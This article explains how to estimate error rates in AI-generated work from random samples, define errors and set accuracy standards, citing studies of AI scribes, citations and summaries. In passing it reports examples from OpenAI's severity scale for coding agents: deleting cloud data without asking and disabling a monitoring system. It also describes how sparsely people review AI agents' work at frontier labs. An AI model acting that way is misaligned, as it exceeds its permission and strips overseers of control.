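# Spot-checking AI-generated work: estimating error rates from samples and setting accuracy standards

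## What a spot-check is and what it can tell you

A spot-check examines a small part of a body of work to learn about the rest. Factories check bolts this way, and auditors check invoices. The statistics behind it go back at least to 1786, when Pierre-Simon Laplace estimated the population of France from a sample and worked out how large a sample would keep the error within a chosen bound. With AI, the work might be a large set of summaries, translations, citations or code changes. Someone reads some of them, marks each one right or wrong, and draws a conclusion about the rest.

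Whether that conclusion holds depends on how many pieces the reader looked at, how they picked them, and, more than people tend to notice, what they were trying to find out.

### Why people sample

An AI system can write a summary in seconds, but a person checking it has to read the original too. If each check takes ten minutes, checking 2,000 summaries takes 333 hours, more than eight working weeks. Checking fifty takes about a day. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to AI systems that write software, makes the general point that output can grow faster than the number of people with the authority to accept it.

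Human review of AI work can be very sparse, and the companies that build the most advanced AI are the extreme case. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates from the companies' own disclosures that people review less than 0.01% of what AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) do inside these firms. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50. These readers look for harmful behaviour rather than mistakes, so the figure doesn't show how accurate the work is.

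The evidence on ordinary workplaces comes from surveys, which appear to conflict at first. YouGov surveyed more than 1,000 Australian professionals and 200 senior decision-makers for the design-software company Figma. Dynamic Business' *A simple checklist for catching AI slop before it reaches your customers* reported in November 2026 that 27% of the professionals and 28% of the decision-makers said their organisation passes on AI-generated work without checking it first. By contrast, *AI Adoption Research*, a telephone survey by the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), found that 84% of businesses using AI reported at least some human input or checking, and only 2% reported none.

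The British interviews took place in early 2025 with the person who oversees technology at each firm, who may not know what colleagues do with a chatbot. But both results can also be true, because a firm that checks most of its AI output and lets the rest through could truthfully answer yes to both questions. Neither survey measured the share of output that anybody read, which is the figure we would want.

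Checking also takes up some of the time that AI saves. In a January survey by the software company Workday, reported by CNBC and cited in Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *AI 'brain fry' shows the hidden cost of workplace automation*, 85% of employees said AI saved them between one and seven hours a week. They also said they lost 40% of that time to correcting, rewriting or fact-checking the output. The 40% is a rough figure, because it comes from employees' own estimates, collected by a vendor. Skipping the check may just leave the work to someone else. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI as moving work downstream, saving the sender time but leaving the recipient to do the verifying.

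Checking is difficult partly because it has no natural end. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, quotes Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology, on this point. People generally know when they have finished writing something, but a checker doesn't know whether there is an error or where it might be, and so doesn't know when to stop. A spot-check of a fixed size sets the stopping point in advance, for example at fifty items. The checker still has to work out how much those fifty items can tell them.

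### Fifty summaries out of two thousand

Suppose an AI system has written 2,000 document summaries. An editor picks 50 at random, reads each one against its original, and finds one that is wrong.

Each summary is an *item*, which the editor marks right or wrong. The 2,000 summaries together are the *batch*. The *error rate* is the share of items in the batch that are wrong by some stated definition. The editor found one wrong item in the 50 checked, but would have to read the whole batch to know its error rate.

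The 50 summaries are a *random sample*, meaning that they were chosen purely by chance and every summary had a known probability of selection, here one in 40. The editor numbers the summaries and has a computer draw 50 of the numbers at random. Taking the first 50 in the folder could give a misleading error rate, because the system may have started with the easy documents.

Reading only what looks doubtful won't give you a reliable error rate either, though plenty of people check AI output that way. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed American adults in May 2025 and got 890 usable answers about checking. Of these, 13% said they always check, 24% said rarely or never, and 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts something they already know. That last approach is a reasonable way to catch blunders,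 but Kelley and colleagues point out that it can fail when the only errors are hard to spot. You also can't learn much about how many hard-to-spot errors there are by counting the obvious ones.

Some evidence suggests that people check AI-generated work less when it looks polished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude and found that users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts when Claude was producing a document, code or another finished product. This evidence is only suggestive, because users may have checked facts outside the chat, where the researchers couldn't see it.

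Checking many items does not correct for bias in how they were chosen. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* heard from more than two million people and still predicted the wrong winner of the presidential election. It had taken its names from telephone directories and magazine subscription lists, and the people on them leaned heavily Republican.

The editor's random sample of 50 summaries contains one bad summary. The best single estimate of the error rate is therefore 2%, which would mean 40 bad summaries in the batch. This estimate is uncertain, because a different random sample of 50 from the same batch could easily have contained no bad summaries, or three, giving an estimate of 0% or 6%.

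A *confidence interval* is a range, calculated from the sample, that shows how large this uncertainty is. The method produces a range containing the true rate in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. If the editor finds one bad summary in a sample of 50 from a batch of 2,000, the 95% interval runs from one bad summary to roughly 210 in the whole batch.

The two ends of the range can be explained without formulas. If the batch held only one bad summary, the chance that it would turn up among the editor's 50 would be 50 in 2,000, or one in 40. If the batch held 210, a sample of 50 would contain about five bad ones on average, and the chance of finding one or none would again be about one in 40. The usual convention is to rule out any total for which the chance of finding so many, or so few, is below one in 40, which leaves the range from one to 210.

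This is a very wide range. At one end the system is nearly perfect, and at the other more than a tenth of its work is wrong. The editor's day of reading has excluded the possibility that a quarter of the summaries are bad, which may be worth knowing, but it has not come close to establishing 98%. (All this also assumes that the editor spots every error in the 50. Real checkers miss some.)

Checking more items narrows the range. The share of the batch that is sampled hardly matters unless the sample includes a good part of the batch. Each randomly drawn summary gives about the same information about the error rate whether the batch contains 2,000 summaries or 200,000.

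| Items in the batch | Items checked | Found wrong | 95% range for the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 50 (2.5%) | 1 | 0.05% to 10.5% |
| 200,000 | 50 (0.025%) | 1 | 0.05% to 10.6% |
| 2,000 | 200 (10%) | 4 | 0.6% to 4.9% |
| 200 | 10 (5%) | 0 | 0% to 30% |
| 200,000 | 10,000 (5%) | 200 | 1.7% to 2.3% |

Making the batch a hundred times larger moves the top of the range by a tenth of a percentage point, but checking four times as many items narrows the range by more than half.

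You can't learn much from the statement "we review 5% of our AI output" alone. A firm with 200 items would read only ten, and could find no errors in them even if 60 of the 200 were bad. If the firm had 200,000 items, it would read 10,000, enough to estimate the error rate to within a fraction of a percentage point. It is more useful to ask how many items the firm read and how it chose them.

Product demonstrations are the smallest samples of all, and the items in them are seldom random. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested six document tasks from financial services on four AI models in three set-ups each, for a total of 72 combinations. In 57 of them, the system got everything right in a single run on a single case, which is the sort of demonstration a steering committee sees. Only 32 met a stricter standard that included 99% accuracy across all cases and repeated runs. Of the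 25 that passed the demonstration but failed the stricter standard, 22 fell short on accuracy. Ahuja is a single independent researcher who set both standards, and different standards would give different counts. Still, one good result is very weak evidence, and more than a third of the combinations that passed the demonstration missed the stricter standard's accuracy requirement.

### Four purposes

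People check AI work for at least four reasons: to estimate the error rate, to decide whether to accept the batch, to find and fix errors, and to learn how the system goes wrong. They often say "we checked a sample" without saying which purpose they had, even though a sample that serves one purpose well can be nearly useless for another.

The editor above was estimating the error rate, which requires a random sample and produces a number with a range around it. Comparing two AI systems, or tracking one from month to month, requires this kind of estimate and usually a sample of far more than 50 items.

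Deciding whether to accept the batch can take less checking than estimating its error rate, because the answer is only yes or no. The editor first needs to set a *tolerated error rate*, the highest rate at which the work is still usable for its purpose. Suppose the editor will use the summaries only to sort documents into rough piles, and can tolerate 15% of them being wrong. Then the sample of 50 is enough, because the whole range of plausible error rates lies below 15%. If the editor can tolerate only 1%, the same sample is too small to decide, because the true rate could be well below 1% or ten times as high.

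Organisations can use the same kind of evidence to decide which outputs a person needs to read. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a scheme in which experts mark the AI's answers on pilot tasks. The organisation uses those marks to calibrate a rule for releasing later answers without human review. Among the rules the marks support, it picks the one that should let the AI handle the largest share of the work.

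A random sample of 50 does little to find and fix errors, which is a different job from estimating the error rate. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 summaries are bad. A random 50 will contain one of them, on average. After the editor corrects it, 39 remain among the 1,950 unread summaries, which still have an error rate of 2%. Reading at random removes errors only in proportion to the amount read, so reading 2.5% of the batch removes 2.5% of the errors, on average. An editor who fixes the one bad summary and then tells a client that the batch "has been checked" is confusing estimating errors with removing them, and the client will probably think the whole batch has been corrected.

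To catch more errors with the same effort, the checker needs some indication of where they are. Ahuja also measured how much this helps when the goal is to leave no more than 1% of the output wrong after human review. When the AI gave no sign of how sure it was, the reviewer had no basis for skipping anything and had to read it all. When the AI had to cite its sources and state its confidence, a reviewer who started with the least confident answers could stop after 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 cases. Most of the test documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones. Even with this help, the editor would have to read about a thousand summaries, twenty times as many as in the spot-check.

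A checker can also decide how closely to review work by what is at stake. Hom (2026), writing for internal auditors in *AI Output*, recommends a quick look at low-stakes internal work and a full hands-on review, every time, of anything that feeds into a key decision or a final audit report. This approach doesn't use sampling, and work where every error matters shouldn't be sampled. But when a checker targets particular items, the results no longer describe the whole batch. If the editor reads the 50 summaries with the lowest stated confidence and finds ten wrong, that doesn't mean 20% of the whole batch is wrong.

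Learning how the system fails takes examples of failure, preferably many and of different kinds, and the editor's sample has supplied only one. An overall rate can also hide a weakness at a particular task. One of the models that Ahuja tested was right on 92.7% of its output across all six tasks, but on only 31.9% when checking whether a closing balance follows from the opening balance and a list of transactions. It did about as well as a coin toss at saying whether the figures agreed, and much worse at giving the size of the discrepancy. A small random sample across all six tasks might have included only two or three items of this type. Someone who wanted to understand the system would do better to pick out the kinds of work where it is likely to struggle, read a good number of examples of each, and record the type of each mistake.

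## Deciding what counts as an error

The editor found one wrong summary among the 50. An equally careful second editor might have found none, or ten, depending on whether a single wrong date is enough to fail a summary whose main point is right. An error rate is meaningful only once the checker has decided what counts as one item, what makes an item wrong, and which *reference standard* to use, meaning the source or expert judgement each item is checked against.

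In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) first reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models led to no traceable work, then rechecked the same papers and put the share of fabricated references at 0.14%. The first audit had used software to extract citations from PDF files. Of the 939 citations it classed as phantoms, 208 match nothing in the papers' reference lists and were probably scraps of tables and captions. The audit also counted a citation as a phantom if its identifier led nowhere, which often happened only because the software had joined the identifier to the text after it. When İlter checked each reference in the papers' source files against publication databases, 652 of the 939 pointed to the works they cited, and none of the 939 was fabricated. The first audit had missed all 13 references that İlter now judges to be fabricated.

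### Choosing the item

The error rate depends heavily on whether the item being checked is a whole document, a paragraph, a claim or a citation. Suppose each report in a set has 30 citations, 1% of all citations are wrong, and the errors are independent, so one wrong citation doesn't change the chance of another in the same report. The chance that all 30 are right is 0.99^30, or about 74%, so about 26% of reports contain at least one wrong citation. The same work is 99% accurate if the item is a citation but only 74% accurate if it is a report, which is the rate that matters to a customer who needs every citation in a report to be right.

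If a share *p* of the parts are wrong and each document has *n* parts, the share of documents with at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of citations wrong | Reports with 10 citations | Reports with 30 | Reports with 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |

The formula can also convert an accuracy standard for whole reports into one for individual citations. If 95% of 30-citation reports must be free of citation errors, no more than about 0.17% of citations can be wrong.

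Real errors tend to cluster, though, and when they do, the formula overestimates the share of reports with an error. Suppose 100 reports have 30 citations each, and 30 of the 3,000 citations, or 1%, are wrong. If each wrong citation is in a different report, 30% of reports have an error, but if they are all in the same report, only 1% do.

İlter's 13 fabricated references were in four of the 50 papers, and two of those papers held 11 of them. If the references had been scattered at random, they would have been in about 11 papers. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examined 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of those papers, 49 had only one or two fabricated citations, and the other four had between 4 and 13 each. Errors also cluster outside citations. In a collection of AI-written image descriptions, *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*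 (2026) found that the worst tenth of the responses contained more than half of all the erroneous text.

Clustering also makes a sample less informative than it looks. Someone who checks 300 citations by reading ten reports from end to end has sampled only ten reports. If nearly all the errors are in one report in 20, those ten have a 60% chance of including none of the bad ones. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, therefore advise choosing items large enough that errors in one don't depend on errors in another. That means sampling at least whole sentences when checking labelled phrases, and whole images when checking objects marked in photographs.

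It is safer to measure the error rates for claims and for responses separately than to calculate one from the other. A chart that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published in August 2025 shows why. For the model gpt-5-main, 9.6% of factual claims were wrong, and the average response had about 6.5 claims, 5.9 of them correct. If the errors were independent, roughly half of the responses would contain one. For responses, the chart gives only the share with a *major* wrong claim, which is 11.6%. Some of the gap comes from errors clustering in the same responses and some from ignoring minor errors, but the chart doesn't show how much comes from each. Readers also can't compare the 11.6% with the response-level rate in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which counts any error and covers only conversations of a kind that users had flagged as inaccurate.

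In a very large batch, the same finding can look alarming or trivial depending on what counts as one item. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. That is an error rate of one in 890 if each paper is an item, or one in 31,000 if each reference is.

A good default is to treat whatever somebody will accept or reject as a whole as one item. The editor's clients either use a summary or don't, so each summary is an item. If the documents vary a lot in length, it helps to count the wrong claims in each one as well, because a longer document has more chances to contain errors.

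### Defining an error, and the standard to mark it against

Much of the published evidence on AI accuracy concerns "hallucinations", but researchers have no agreed definition of the word, as *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) points out. Two sets of marking rules from 2026 treat the same behaviour differently. The rules in *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) count a wrong answer that comes with hesitation or an "I don't know" as an error but not a hallucination. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), which covers image descriptions, also leaves expressions of uncertainty unmarked, but it counts any factual claim that a reader can't verify from the image as a hallucination. By that rule, a caption to a photo of the Eiffel Tower would contain a hallucination if it correctly added that the tower opened in 1889.

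It can be sensible to count a true fact in a summary as an error if it isn't in the source document. The extra fact misleads a client who relies on the summary to know what the document says, but a client who wants to know about the subject may welcome it. The editor has to decide which of these uses the summaries are for.

The reference standard needs the same care, because an answer can be right by one edition of a source and wrong by another. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) sorted 606 cases where a verifier had flagged an AI answer about European heart guidelines. Fewer than half (284) were true hallucinations. Another 37 were mismatches between versions, 50 were deviations between sources, and 235 were the verifier's mistakes.

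An official-looking reference can also be wrong. *HALAS* (2026), a study of speech-recognition software, used recordings that came with transcripts. The people marking the software's output often found errors in those transcripts because they also listened to the audio. The editor should likewise mark each summary against the version of the original document that the AI received, not against an earlier summary or personal knowledge of the subject.

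### One note in three

The fullest measurement of how much the definition of an error matters comes from medicine, where AI scribes draft a doctor's note from a consultation. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes, as one product wrote two notes per consultation. Fifty-seven of the consultations were recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American outpatient visits, and the team wrote the other 40. The scribes had no patient records to use.

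The team counted errors in two stages. First, an AI model, Claude Opus 5, checked every note twelve times, looking for one known kind of failure on eleven passes and for anything else on the other. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pass on. Then two models, Opus 5 again and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, read the full note and transcript for each candidate and tried to refute it. A third model settled any disagreement. This left 618 findings, and 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%) had at least one.

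Some of these failures are serious. Two of the products recorded physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultation was by telephone. Where a patient's name was inaudible, one note called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. A scribe connected to a patient record would have had the name, so Fox and colleagues also give the rate excluding invented identities and dates, 24.8%.

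The 618 findings include duplicates, because several of the twelve passes could catch the same error. The team's main estimate is about 265 distinct errors, though a cruder way of grouping the findings gives 352 to 529. The difference matters when converting a count of errors into a share of notes with errors. If 618 independent errors had fallen at random on 565 notes, about two thirds of the notes would have had at least one. With 265 errors, the share would have been 37%, much closer to the 31% that the team counted, and the remaining gap could be due to errors clustering in the same notes.

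Two clinicians then checked samples of the results without knowing which candidates the AI panel had upheld. A physician co-author agreed with 20 of 21 findings, and an independent clinician agreed with 12 of 12 others. The samples also included 13 candidates that the panel had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine errors. Together they rejected only one of the 46 items. Perhaps nearly everything they saw was a real error, or perhaps clinicians who are asked to confirm an error tend to confirm it. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't show which explanation is right.

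The clinicians seemed to be using a looser standard than the panel, so the team measured how much the difference could affect the results. They had Opus 5 rejudge the 1,295 candidate errors in 115 of the notes, using the same evidence but a more lenient instruction. The original, strict instruction was to refute a candidate if that was "at all defensible" and to reject it when in doubt. The lenient one was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if it was minor or arguable.

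| Who judged, and how | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model settling splits, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Between 28% and 97% of the same notes contain an error, depending on the standard. Swapping one strict model for another doubled the share. The lenient review upheld every candidate error that the strict panel had upheld, plus 889 more. For example, the strict panel upheld 4.3% of the candidates involving text under the wrong heading, while the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%. Both correctly identified where the text was, but they applied different standards for whether its placement counted as an error.

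Neither figure is the true rate, and no outside authority can choose between them. Both also omit any error missed by all twelve passes. The researchers work for a company that sells evaluation tools, but they used none of its commercial products to count the errors, and they published their instructions and verdicts in full. A hospital comparing two scribes would need each supplier's instructions and verdicts, because a product with a reported error rate of 30% could easily be better than one with 10% if the suppliers counted errors differently.

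### Grading how serious an error is

A checker can avoid much of the argument over strict and lenient standards by sorting errors into *severity classes* and reporting a rate for each. Fox and colleagues used three classes: critical errors, which would plausibly change clinical action or safety; supporting errors, which make the record worse without changing what happens next; and peripheral errors, which have no plausible consequence. They graded 476 of 617 findings as critical, but the earlier stages had already removed most of the trivial errors, so this doesn't mean that most scribe errors are critical.

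Classes work best with examples. For its coding agents, OpenAI grades misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and defines level 3 as something a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to. People could disagree about that wording, so the company lists examples, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking or disabling a monitoring system.

Even with written definitions, graders can disagree about where one class ends and the next begins. When the two clinicians regraded 32 of the scribe findings, 25 of their grades matched the original and none was more than one class away. But the physician author's four disagreements all moved the finding up a class, while the independent clinician's three all moved it down. A small shift between neighbouring classes from one month to the next may therefore only reflect who did the grading.

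The editor could call an error critical if it might lead a reader to a wrong decision and minor if it wouldn't, then classify each summary by its worst error. Suppose the one bad summary has a critical error, and four others that the editor let through each have a misspelt name. The rate of critical errors is then 2%, and the rate of summaries with any error is 10%. Both figures are useful to a client, but combining them into a single score would hide the critical error rate, which matters more.

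### Writing the rules down and marking twice

Most definitions fall apart on the first awkward case, so it pays to write the rules before marking and try them on a few items outside the sample. For the summaries they might be:

- Compare the summary only with the original document.
- Mark it wrong if any statement contradicts the original or has no support there, even if the statement is true.
- Mark it wrong if it leaves out a decision, a deadline or a sum of money.
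- Accept a fact that appears anywhere in the summary, even in an odd place.
- Ignore spelling and style unless they change the meaning.
- If the original doesn't settle the matter, mark the summary "unsettled" and write down why.

Rules like the fourth can change the error rate a lot. Fox and colleagues had a model review 40 of the omissions that their panel had rejected, and in ten of them the missing fact was somewhere else in the note. A doctor who looks for allergies under "Allergies" might well call that an omission. If the editor changes a rule halfway through the sample, the summaries already marked need marking again.

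Having a second person mark the same items independently will show whether the rules are clear. The simplest measure is the share of items on which the two agree, but it overstates their agreement when errors are rare. Suppose two editors check the same 50 summaries, and each marks a different one as wrong. They agree on 48 of the 50, or 96%, even though they don't agree on any of the errors.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. If *A* is the observed agreement and *C* is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (*A* − *C*) ÷ (1 − *C*), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Two editors who each pass 98% of summaries would agree 96.08% of the time by chance, which gives the pair above a kappa of about −0.02. The two AI reviewers in the scribe study agreed on 86.2% of candidates. One upheld 9.4% and the other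 18.7%, so they would have agreed on about 75% by chance, and their kappa was 0.44, which is only moderate. Yandi (2026), in *Operating characteristics of agreement metrics in AI-based scoring*, warns that kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one answer is much more common than the other. It is best to report both kappa and raw agreement, along with the number of errors each marker found.

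Clear rules and a firm reference standard seem to help. The two markers in *Halluscoring 2026* worked from verified answers with supporting evidence, and their kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for each of the 17 models they marked. In *HALAS*, ten people shared the marking. Two of them marked each recording independently, and a third settled any differences. Their kappa was 0.87, after the team had removed ambiguous recordings. Agreement was much lower in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, where three people marked errors in image descriptions letter by letter, and 80% to 86% of the marked characters were marked by only one of them. Their written definition left them unsure where an error began and ended and how to treat true facts that the image couldn't confirm. Marking whole sentences would probably have brought them closer together.

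High agreement doesn't mean the marks are correct. Klie and colleagues note that well-regarded datasets contain a fair number of wrong labels despite high agreement between annotators. If two editors both skip the appendix, they will both pass a summary that gets the appendix wrong, and their kappa will still be high. Two markers can also rely on the same wrong reference document or share a mistaken belief about the subject. Double marking tests whether the rules produce consistent marks. To learn whether the marks are right, somebody has to check some of the items on which the markers agreed, either against the source or with an expert who has the source in hand.

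### Items that nobody can settle

Sometimes the source is illegible or contradictory, and more marking can't settle whether the work is correct. Suppose that besides the one wrong summary, the editor has two whose originals are too badly scanned to read.

| Treatment of the two unsettled summaries | Calculation | Error rate | Bad summaries in 2,000, if the sample is typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as right | 1 ÷ 50 | 2% | 40 |
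| Leave them out | 1 ÷ 48 | 2.1% | 42 |
| Count them as wrong | 3 ÷ 50 | 6% | 120 |

Leaving out the unsettled summaries assumes that they are wrong about as often as the others. That is doubtful here, because a scan the editor can't read may have been unreadable to the AI as well. The resulting error rate describes only the legible documents. Counting unsettled items as right is also an assumption, and it is easy to make without noticing. The strict panel in the scribe study did this by rejecting any candidate error it was unsure of.

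The editor can avoid the problem by reporting both rates, 2% if the unsettled summaries are right and 6% if they are wrong. İlter did this with four references that nobody could confirm as real or fabricated. Counting all four as fabricated raises the rate from 0.14% to 0.19%, which changes nothing important. İlter also separated references that a completed search didn't find from those where the search failed, because a database that doesn't respond is no evidence that a paper doesn't exist.

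The unsettled summaries matter more to the editor than the known errors because there are twice as many of them. Checking more summaries won't close the gap between 2% and 6%, since a larger sample will probably contain the same share of bad scans. The editor would do better to ask for cleaner copies of the originals.

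## Setting the error rate the work must meet

It's best to set the acceptable error rate before checking starts, because an editor who has just measured 2% will be tempted to decide that 2% is fine.

People often pick a round number for the acceptable error rate. The editor could do better by finding out how often competent people get the same work wrong, or by weighing the harm an error would do against the effort of looking for it. Sometimes a law or contract already sets the limit. The people affected by the errors may also have a view on what it should be.

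### How often people get it wrong

The *human baseline* is the error rate of competent people doing the same work under ordinary conditions. It is an attractive standard because the alternative to an AI's summary is usually a busy colleague's summary, which won't be perfect either.

Measured baselines can be worse than people expect. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) cite earlier studies that found human error rates of 3% to 6% on general X-rays, and 10% to 14% on deciding whether a knee shows osteoarthritis. Their hospital in Copenhagen had just started using an AI tool for knees with a 13% error rate in an outside test, about the same as the human rate. The tool misclassified its first patient. The team members had spent almost a year planning for it and were surprised at how sceptical they became,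 although a tool with that error rate will get the first patient wrong about one time in eight.

The standard also depends on which people the AI is compared with. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, 30.3% said that an AI's error rate must match that of the best-performing dermatologist. Most patients don't see the best-performing dermatologist, so this standard is much higher than current practice. Working conditions matter as well, because the knee figures come from a controlled research setting and a radiologist at the end of a long shift may do worse.

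A fair comparison must define errors the same way for AI and human work. In *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on measuring the time AI saves, Lijo (2026) recommends that finished work done with and without AI be checked by an auditor who doesn't know which is which. The editor could ask colleagues to write 50 summaries, mix them with 50 of the AI's, and mark all 100 by the same rules.

The baseline is the normal error rate, which may still be too high. If people get 12% of something wrong and patients suffer for it, an AI that also gets 12% wrong leaves patients no better off. An AI can also make different mistakes from people at the same rate, and Lenskjold and colleagues leave open whether people would tolerate that.

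### What an error costs

Another way to set the limit is to ask when checking stops being worth the time. Lijo derives a rule for this from the mathematics of search. Suppose a share *q* of the AI's drafts have a defect, which takes a checker κ minutes on average to find and *R* minutes to repair. If nobody finds it, someone, often not the checker, spends *c* minutes dealing with the consequences.

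Consider the first minute of checking. The chance that there is a defect is *q*, and the chance of finding it in that minute, if it's there, is about 1/κ. Finding it saves *c* − *R* minutes. On average, then, a minute of checking saves *q*(*c* − *R*)/κ minutes, and it pays only if that is more than one. This gives the break-even error rate:

κ ÷ (*c* − *R*)

Suppose finding a defect takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10, and missing it wastes 600 minutes (ten hours). The break-even error rate is then 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%, so checking the AI's work is worthwhile only if more than about one draft in 118 is wrong. Showing that the error rate is below that would take about 350 checks in a row with no defects.

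The result depends heavily on *c*. An editor who counts only the hour spent apologising to a client would put *c* at 60, which gives a break-even rate of 10%. Counting the ten hours the client lost brings the rate back to 0.85%. Lijo offers no way to measure *c*, so whoever sets the limit has to estimate it, preferably after asking the people who deal with the errors.

The same reasoning determines when to stop checking. The chance that an undetected defect remains falls as the check goes on. Once it reaches the break-even rate, another minute of checking isn't worthwhile. The best checking time is therefore κ × ln(*q* ÷ break-even rate), where ln is the natural logarithm.

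| AI's error rate | Best checking time per draft | Drafts that still have a defect afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | none | 0.1% |

A better AI saves time at first, but it reduces the errors that reach the client only once it is good enough to go unchecked. Cutting its error rate from 10% to 1% saves 11.5 minutes a draft, yet the client receives just as many defects as before. While the work still needs checking, fewer errors will get through if they are made easier to find, for instance by having the AI cite the page each statement comes from, or if their consequences are taken more seriously.

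All this rests on strong assumptions. Each draft has at most one defect that matters, repairs always work, and there are no false alarms. The checker searches at a steady pace with no idea where the defect might be, so the chance of still not having found it falls exponentially with time. The checker also knows the AI's true error rate, tries to minimise the total time everyone spends, and reads for a time fixed in advance, even after finding a problem.

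Lijo relaxed some of these assumptions. If the checker stops at the first defect, the share that escapes is no longer constant. It is 0.84% when the AI is wrong 2% of the time, 0.77% at 10% and 0.60% at 30%, so slightly more gets through when the AI is better. Under other assumptions about how quickly a checker finds defects, the formula for checking time no longer holds. A more robust result is that checkers who overestimate the AI's accuracy finish no later and let through at least as many errors. This held in all 12 comparisons Lijo ran with other detection curves.

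Lijo also tried the idea on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short briefs of company figures. Lijo instructed it to count a full check as 27 minutes and an escaped error as ten hours, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the drafts were wrong. The reviewer switched from checking nothing to checking everything near that point, whereas the model predicts a gradual increase. When the stated rate was 10% or more, the reviewer checked every line and no errors escaped, so the experiment doesn't support the prediction that a small, steady number would get through. But when Lijo gave it 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30% and said the rate was 3%, wrong figures got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. Anybody who uses the rule needs a measured error rate, since a supplier's optimistic figure could let errors through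 in the same way.

The editor takes ten minutes to read a summary against its original. If this check catches every error, checking the whole batch is worthwhile when the error rate exceeds 10 ÷ (*c* − *R*). At 2%, the time lost to a wrong summary must exceed the time needed to repair it by at least 500 minutes, or over eight hours, and few summaries matter that much. But the editor's sample is also consistent with a rate of 10.5%, at which a difference of 95 minutes would be enough. The sample of 50 is therefore too small to settle whether to check the whole batch, unless a wrong summary wastes very little time or a great deal.

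Checked AI work can be worse than unaided human work and still be worth having, so whether to use the AI is a separate question. Lijo gives the example of a tool that saves 18 minutes a task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks. The tool is worth using only if each error wastes less than 600 minutes. Lijo makes the same calculation for an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task they knew the AI handled badly. Consultants who used the AI after some training were 11.5 minutes faster, but only 60% of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those who worked without it. The AI was worth using only if somebody could correct a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes.

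### What people say they would accept

After the knee tool's mistake, Lenskjold and colleagues asked their department what error rate it would tolerate in reports on knee osteoarthritis. At a morning conference in February 2022, radiologists, radiographers, secretaries and administrators answered through a polling app, first for staff and then for an AI. The average acceptable error rate was 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI. The tool's rate was 13%, higher than both.

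This was an informal poll of 44 people in one department, and everyone answered the question about people first. The team excluded a forty-fifth respondent, who would have tolerated error rates of 30% from people and 80% from AI. Including that person raises the averages to about 11.7% for people and 8.4% for AI, and narrows the gap from 4.5 percentage points to 3.3. It's reasonable to conclude that these colleagues were stricter with AI, but not to adopt their 6.8% average as a standard.

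A Swedish survey gives better evidence. For *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026), Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues posted a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults in 2025. Replies came from 45% of the physicians and 31% of the other adults. The questionnaire described three tasks: deciding whether a patient with chest pain needs emergency care, doing the same for a sore throat, and spotting a heart attack on an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. For each task, the researchers gave the current human performance, then asked how many cases an AI should be allowed to get wrong.

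| Chest pain | Nurse now | Physicians' minimum for AI | Public's minimum for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies correctly referred, out of 100 | 84 | 95 | 100 |
| Patients referred unnecessarily, out of 100 who don't need it | 66 | 50 | 50 |

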